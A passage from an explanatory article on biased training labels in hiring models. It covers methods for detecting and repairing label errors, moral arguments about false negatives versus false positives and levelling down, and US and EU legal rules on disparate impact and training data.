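| Adult | 17.5%, 9 | 21.5%, 16 | 17.5%, 10 |
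| COMPAS | 30.1%, 16 | 32.1%, 19 | 41.2%, 4 |
| Law school | 9.2%, 8 | 22.3%, 31 | 9.4%, 1 |
| Credit default | 18.9%, 1 | 20.3%, 2 | 21.4%, 2 |

Zhang and colleagues write that their method consistently had the smallest fairness violations, but reweighting had much smaller gaps in COMPAS and the law school data, though its error rate in COMPAS was 11 points higher. Pruning did relatively better when they added label errors in both directions. At flip rates of 20%, its error rate in Adult was 15.8%, compared with 18.9% for reweighting and 22.6% for ordinary confident learning. A likely reason is that pruning can remove false positives from A, while reweighting B's records leaves them in place.

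Confidence methods also can't distinguish between people with identical files. Suppose 100 members of B have the same file and 90 of them are qualified. The record correctly lists the 10 unqualified people as unqualified, but it also lists 18 of the qualified people that way. A model gives all 28 the same rating, so the method must delete all of them or none. If it deletes them all, everyone with such a file appears qualified in the remaining records.

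### Finding out which labels are wrong

A large employer could get some clues about the errors in its records by checking whether the gap between groups is wider among applicants with strong files or weak ones. In the worked example, missing a quarter of B's qualified members would produce a gap of 22.5 points among applicants with a 90% chance of being qualified, and only 2.5 points among those with a 10% chance. Favouring A would produce gaps of about 1 point and 13 points respectively. This check works only if errors are random within each group and applicants with equally strong files are equally qualified. If managers mostly overlook the weaker of B's qualified applicants, false negatives will look like favouritism towards A.

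*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* uses confident learning to estimate the direction of each group's label errors without true labels. A method like this needs a model that confidently predicts a different label when the recorded one is wrong. In hiring, a model may have learned the managers' bias so well that it predicts the same wrong labels.

New evidence about a random sample of people is more reliable. If managers missed 100 good members of B, one in seven of the 700 people recorded as unqualified in B is qualified, so reassessing 50 of them should find about seven qualified people. If the errors are all in A, the same check should find none. A quarter of the 400 people recorded as qualified in A would then be unqualified, so reassessing 50 of those should find 12 or 13 mistakes.

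The assessors also make mistakes. If they misjudge one person in ten, they will call about 11 of the 50 members of B qualified under the first history and about five under the second. That gap still separates the two histories, though less clearly. A history with errors in both groups would be harder to recognise. To avoid repeating the managers' bias, the assessors should judge fresh work samples without knowing which group each person belongs to.

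Trial hires give better evidence about B's rejected applicants, but they are expensive. Even if the managers had missed 100 qualified applicants, about 43 of 50 randomly chosen trial hires would be unqualified. An employer could save money by hiring only the rejected applicants with the strongest files for trials, but it would then learn little about the rest. Checking A's positives costs less, since many of those people already work there.

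A small checked sample can also help repair the whole dataset. Sulaiman and Roy describe a medical method in which an expert checks some patients' labels against their charts. A model learns from this "alignment set" which kinds of label tend to be wrong and adjusts the weight of every record. Unlike the methods that use only group totals, this can correct errors in either direction, and it can handle errors that depend on the file if the sample covers enough kinds of people.

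Checked labels would also allow the use of influence functions, which estimate how giving a training record more weight would change a model's errors. Records that increase those errors are likely to be mislabelled. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, tested this on images of the digits 4 and 9 after relabelling 20% of the training 9s as 4s. At one threshold, the method caught almost 90% of the altered labels and flagged only 0.4% of the others. With chest X-rays, where they changed 20% of the positive labels for one disease to negative, the altered records again tended to have higher influence scores. They needed trustworthy test labels to identify the model's errors, and hiring data has no such labels until somebody checks some records.

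### Collecting more labels from the same source

People often respond to an unfair model by collecting more data, especially about the disadvantaged group. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky, 2022) shows that this can make the model more unfair if the new labels are as biased as the old ones.

One study treated the recorded incomes in the Adult dataset as biased labels for what people deserved to earn. To create "true" labels, it changed randomly chosen women's labels from low to high income until the same share of women and men had high-income labels. It then trained a model on the original labels of five men and five women and added up to 190 more people, one at a time. It used a method designed to improve both fairness and accuracy to choose whose label to collect next.

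The model was less accurate for women than for men on the true labels, and the gap widened as the data grew. On the recorded labels, it appeared more accurate for women, and the gap shrank. The recorded labels are misleading because so few women have positive ones. A model that predicts a low income for every woman would be right about 90% of the time on the recorded labels but only about two thirds of the time on the true ones. A method that directs effort towards the group with lower accuracy on the recorded labels would therefore help men.

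The true labels in that experiment were invented, but Li and colleagues found the same pattern in real judgements of offensive language. About ten people had labelled each of 1,471 Twitter posts. For each post, the researchers trained a model on the label from the person with the largest bias against African American English, and used a more careful set of labels as the standard. As they added training posts, the accuracy gap between dialects shrank when measured against the biased labels but grew when measured against the careful ones. The researchers deliberately chose a bad case, but it resembles a firm where one biased manager screens every application.

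The finding fits the experiments with deliberately added label errors in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, where leaving a group out of the training data was often better for that group than including it with mislabelled records. More data from the same managers helps a model learn their decision patterns more exactly, including the bias.

Biased labels can also mislead an employer choosing between methods. Li and colleagues compared five ways of deciding whose label to collect next. In both datasets, the method that looked fairest on the biased labels could be the least fair when judged by the better labels.

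## Whether one error is worse: moral and legal arguments

An employer that can't tell which labels are wrong still has to choose a repair, and the choice depends partly on which mistake it would rather risk. Promoting members of B may record unqualified people as qualified, while demoting members of A may record qualified people as unqualified.

Changing an old label doesn't give anybody a job, so the moral arguments are mostly about later hiring decisions. Whether it is worse to reject a qualified applicant or to select an unqualified one depends a good deal on whether the number of places is limited.

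### Rejecting someone who is qualified

One view is that wrongly rejecting a qualified applicant is worse than wrongly selecting an unqualified one. The qualified applicant loses an opportunity they had a claim to, while the unqualified applicant had no such claim and loses nothing by being selected. Equal opportunity, the rule that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016, fits this view because it compares only how often qualified people are selected. A firm can satisfy the rule while selecting unqualified members of A much more often than unqualified members of B.

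The view is most plausible when places are unlimited. Suppose a free online course admits everyone whom a model judges ready, and the model wrongly refuses 10 people from group B and wrongly admits 10 from group A. The 10 from group B miss a course they could have passed, and the 10 from group A probably waste some of their own time. The comparison is harder if the model decides who may practise as a nurse, because 10 incompetent nurses could injure their patients.

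When an employer has a fixed number of places and fills them all, each unqualified person selected means one more qualified person rejected. Suppose 12 qualified people apply for 10 places. At least two of them must be rejected, but if the employer gives two places to unqualified people, four will be. Someone who cares only about qualified people being rejected therefore has the same reason to object to unqualified people being selected.

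### Getting a place without earning it

If fairness is a matter of comparison, an unearned advantage can be as unfair as an undeserved loss. Suppose two students fail an exam by the same margin, and the examiner passes the student from group A but not the one from group B. The student from B got the correct result but still has a complaint, because the examiner held that student to a stricter standard. The complaint doesn't depend on a limit to how many people can pass, so on this view the online course is also unfair to unqualified members of B.

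It doesn't settle what the examiner should do, though. Passing both students would remove the inequality, and so would failing both.

Where places are limited, someone who holds this view can also argue that the two errors are the same wrong, because each undeserved place is one that a qualified applicant lost. This is true of the 12 applicants above, but not if only eight qualified people apply for the 10 places. An employer that fills all 10 must then take two unqualified people, and nobody qualified loses out. Even when a qualified applicant does lose out, that person may belong to A, since a manager who favours old friends will pass over better applicants from both groups. The number of undeserved places in A is therefore a poor estimate of how many places B has lost.

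### Whether error rates measure fairness at all

Some philosophers reject the premise of both views, that a count of errors measures unfairness. Robert Long, in *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2021), argues against using equal false positive rates to measure fairness. Brian Hedden argued more broadly that year that most of the statistical rules are not necessary for fairness. His argument uses an example of people who hold coins, which a reply published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains.

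The example can be adapted to hiring. There are twenty people in each of two rooms, and each person has a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. A person is qualified if their coin lands heads. An employer with no limit on places selects everyone whose coin has at least a 50% chance of heads.

| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 20 with a 60% chance | 10 with a 90% chance, 10 with a 30% chance |
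| Expected number qualified | 12 | 12 |
| Selected, no limit on places | 20 | 10 |
| True positive rate | 100% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 100% | 12.5% |
| Selected, 10 places | 0 | 10 |

The employer has applied one rule to everyone and used all the available information, so it is hard to see who has a complaint. Yet both error rates differ widely between the rooms, even though the rooms have the same base rate. With only 10 places, the employer takes the ten 90% coins, and both of room 1's error rates drop from 100% to zero. Neither pattern seems to show bias against either room.

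The example works because the coins show the true chances. A model trained on mislabelled records gets some of those chances wrong. If the records miss a third of room 2's qualified people, the 90% coins look like 60% coins and tie with everyone in room 1. If they miss slightly more, room 1 gets all 10 places, and the employer can expect six qualified hires instead of nine. The people with 90% coins then have a serious complaint, because the employer has misjudged their chances. One can therefore accept Hedden's argument about error rates and still think that label errors are unfair.

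The reply to Hedden concludes that his argument doesn't apply to most automated decision systems in use today, and that some of the rules he dismisses might be necessary for a few of them. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman had already defended the use of error rates in 2020, arguing that fairness concerns how we treat people and not just what we believe about them. She regards a gap in error rates as a sign of unfairness, not proof of it. The coin example doesn't refute this more modest claim, since a gap would still give an employer a reason to check its labels.

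People who reject error rates as a measure of fairness sometimes turn to equal calibration, the requirement that a score mean the same thing in every group. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that in ordinary hiring we don't think a lack of calibration amounts to unfair bias. Suppose that 80% of the men and 84% of the women whom an interviewer rates "strong" turn out well. Few people would call the interviewer unfair on that evidence alone. Poor calibration is more troubling when it is caused by managers who overlooked good women, but then the objection is to what the managers did.

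### Why employers fear bad hires more

An employer has its own reasons to treat a bad hire as worse than a wrong rejection. A bad hire draws a salary, takes up colleagues' time and may be difficult to dismiss, which can justify caution. The mistake is also visible, unlike a wrong rejection, and the manager who made it may get the blame. This difference in visibility doesn't justify caution, but it may make managers more cautious than the firm's interests require.

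Caution can burden groups unequally even when every label is correct. Suppose the employer in the coin example would lose four times as much from a bad hire as it would gain from a good one, and so sets its bar at 0.8. It selects 10 people from room 2 and nobody from room 1, although 12 people in each room are qualified. People in room 1 lose out because their coins don't distinguish qualified people from unqualified ones. The same could happen to a real group if an employer doesn't know the universities its members attended or the companies they worked for. If that group is B and its records also contain false negatives, the errors add to the burden, because they raise a high bar by more than a low one.

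The employer's calculation leaves out everyone else's costs. The earlier formula counted only the gain from a qualified hire (u₊) and the loss from an unqualified one (u₋). Let w be what a qualified applicant loses by being turned down, and h the harm that an unqualified hire does to customers, patients or colleagues. Counting all four, the best bar is

(u₋ + h) / (u₊ + u₋ + h + w).

If u₊ = 1, u₋ = 4 and nothing else is counted, the bar is 0.8. Adding w = 3 lowers it to 0.5, and also adding h = 4 raises it to 0.67. People who disagree about which error is worse can be understood as disagreeing about w and h, which will be different for an online course and a nursing register. A private firm may also argue that it owes applicants a fair assessment but has no duty to count their losses as its own, though this argument is less convincing from a public university or a licensing body.

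If the number of places is fixed and the weights w and h are the same for every applicant, the best choice is always the people most likely to be qualified, whatever the values of w and h. A committee filling 10 places therefore doesn't need to agree on which error is worse. It still has to rank the applicants correctly, and errors in either group's labels can make that ranking wrong.

### Levelling down

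Demoting members of A, as massaging and FairMaj do, is open to the familiar objection that equality can be achieved by making the better-off group worse off. Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that it denies something valuable to more people than necessary and does not directly benefit the disadvantaged group. On that account, levelling down can be defended only by valuing equality above everything else or by pointing to indirect benefits, such as better opportunities later.

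Whether the objection applies to a label repair depends on which labels were wrong. Suppose, in the earlier example of one record with several possible histories, that the employer has no limit on places and managers had overlooked good members of B. Demoting members of A would then only make the employer as strict with A as it already is with B. Qualified people in A would lose places and nobody in B would gain one, which is levelling down.

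If managers had favoured A instead, demotion would still not get anyone in B a place, but the people who lost their places would be people the employer never meant to select.

In this second case, the natural reply to the levelling-down objection is that a false credential harms people other than its holder. It harms patients and customers, who rely on the work. It also harms qualified holders of the same credential, including those in A, if employers learn that it doesn't mean much. Avoiding these harms is a benefit of demotion that a comparison between groups of applicants would leave out. The reply is much weaker for a course or a trial period, where an unqualified person can fail without hurting anyone.

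The levelling-down objection also loses its force when the number of places is fixed, because the place that one person loses goes to someone else. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* makes the same exception for cases where the lost opportunity passes to the disadvantaged group, which it doesn't count as levelling down.

### US law: equal protection and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It doesn't treat one error as worse than the other, and it applies the same standard to every group's claims. Several appeals courts used to require extra evidence from majority-group plaintiffs, but in June 2025 a unanimous Supreme Court rejected that requirement as inconsistent with the statute's text and the Court's precedents, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of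 Youth Services*. A qualified member of group A who loses a job because an employer overcorrected can therefore sue on the same terms as a qualified member of group B who loses one because the employer made no correction.

*Ames* involved disparate treatment, in which an employer treats someone worse because of their group. Title VII also covers disparate impact, in which a neutral practice harms one group more than others. The Supreme Court recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity.

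The four-fifths guideline is a rule of thumb for spotting disparities worth investigating. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978.

Federal policy has turned against this approach. In April 2025 an executive order told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on legal questions, went further. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) concludes that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they hold employers liable for unequal results whatever their likely intent, and so push them towards race-based decisions. Under its reading, disparate impact would remain only as a means of detecting probable intentional discrimination. Aptitude tests and similar procedures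 would count as job-related unless they had no plausible connection to the job, and the plaintiff would have to prove that an alternative worked just as well.

That last requirement could be very hard to meet when the labels are biased. The experiments with planted errors showed that a fairer model can look less accurate on a biased record even when it is more accurate. A court that relied on the employer's record would then wrongly find the fairer model less effective. The plaintiff would need independent evidence of who was qualified, which a rejected applicant would struggle to collect.

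Former leaders of agencies including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, dispute the opinion. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, they object that it relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. The opinion guides the executive branch but doesn't bind the courts, and the 1991 statute remains in force, so private plaintiffs can still bring these claims. The opinion doesn't address age discrimination.

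The Guidelines may not last much longer. The federal government's personnel office removed references to them from its hiring rules, effective July 31, 2026, though the law firm NT Lakis expects little practical effect on private employers. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind its interpretive parts of the Guidelines, effective in January 2027. The proposal went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC says rescission would not change how other agencies apply the Guidelines.

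### Can a US employer edit labels by group?

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or to use different cutoffs, because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Setting a separate cutoff for each group seems very close to what the Act forbids, at least if a model's prediction counts as a test score. Editing training labels is further from it, because the edited labels belong to past applicants and all later applicants face the same model and cutoff. But changing negative labels to positive for members of group B can raise the predictions for new applicants from B, and a court might focus on that effect rather than on the stage at which it arose.

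The other rule comes from *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results, partly because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have been liable. The Court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to make it fair to people of every race. An employer that repairs its training data before anyone applies can argue that it is designing a test, but retraining a model after seeing whom it selected is closer to what New Haven did.

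The Office of Legal Counsel would probably reject the first argument for most of the repairs in the previous section. In its view, even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Massaging has that purpose, because it changes labels until the groups' rates match. The office's opinion allows race-based remedies only for "specific instances of past discrimination". In June 2026, the EEOC withdrew its guidelines encouraging voluntary affirmative action. J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court's two main decisions permitting some such plans still stand.

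How an employer decides which labels to change may therefore matter more than the direction of the change. Blind reassessment, with the same standard for everyone, corrects labels based on evidence about each person's work. If most of the corrections help B, that is because most of the errors hurt B. This approach seems much easier to defend than choosing people by group until two totals match, and it is also a better way to find the errors. However, neither the 1991 ban nor *Ricci* mentions training data, and how far either applies to it is unsettled.

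### EU law: a duty to examine the data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act regulates the training data of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring. Developers must examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them. The text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, specifically mentions cases where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as when a model's rejections become next year's negative labels. It also requires data to be free of errors "to the best extent possible", without distinguishing false negatives from false positives.

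Article 10 also covers labelling and the assumptions developers make about what their data "are supposed to measure and represent". Under it, the developers of the résumé screener that Cowgill studied would have had to address the difference between receiving an offer and being able to do the job.

These duties don't apply to hiring systems yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027 for a group of uses that includes employment. A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. It's unclear whether retraining a model on repaired labels would count as a significant change. If it did, a private employer could keep a biased model outside the rules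 by not retraining it.

An employer can't look for group-linked errors without knowing who belongs to which group, and European data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnic origin. The omnibus widens an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems use such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Employers that use these systems may now do so too, if the bias is likely to lead to unlawful discrimination or to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The exception applies only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate. The employer must keep the sensitive data secure, not share it, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

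This permission lets an employer check whether qualified members of B are missing from the positive labels, but not promote people by group until the totals match. Equal-treatment law still governs how the employer acts on what it finds.
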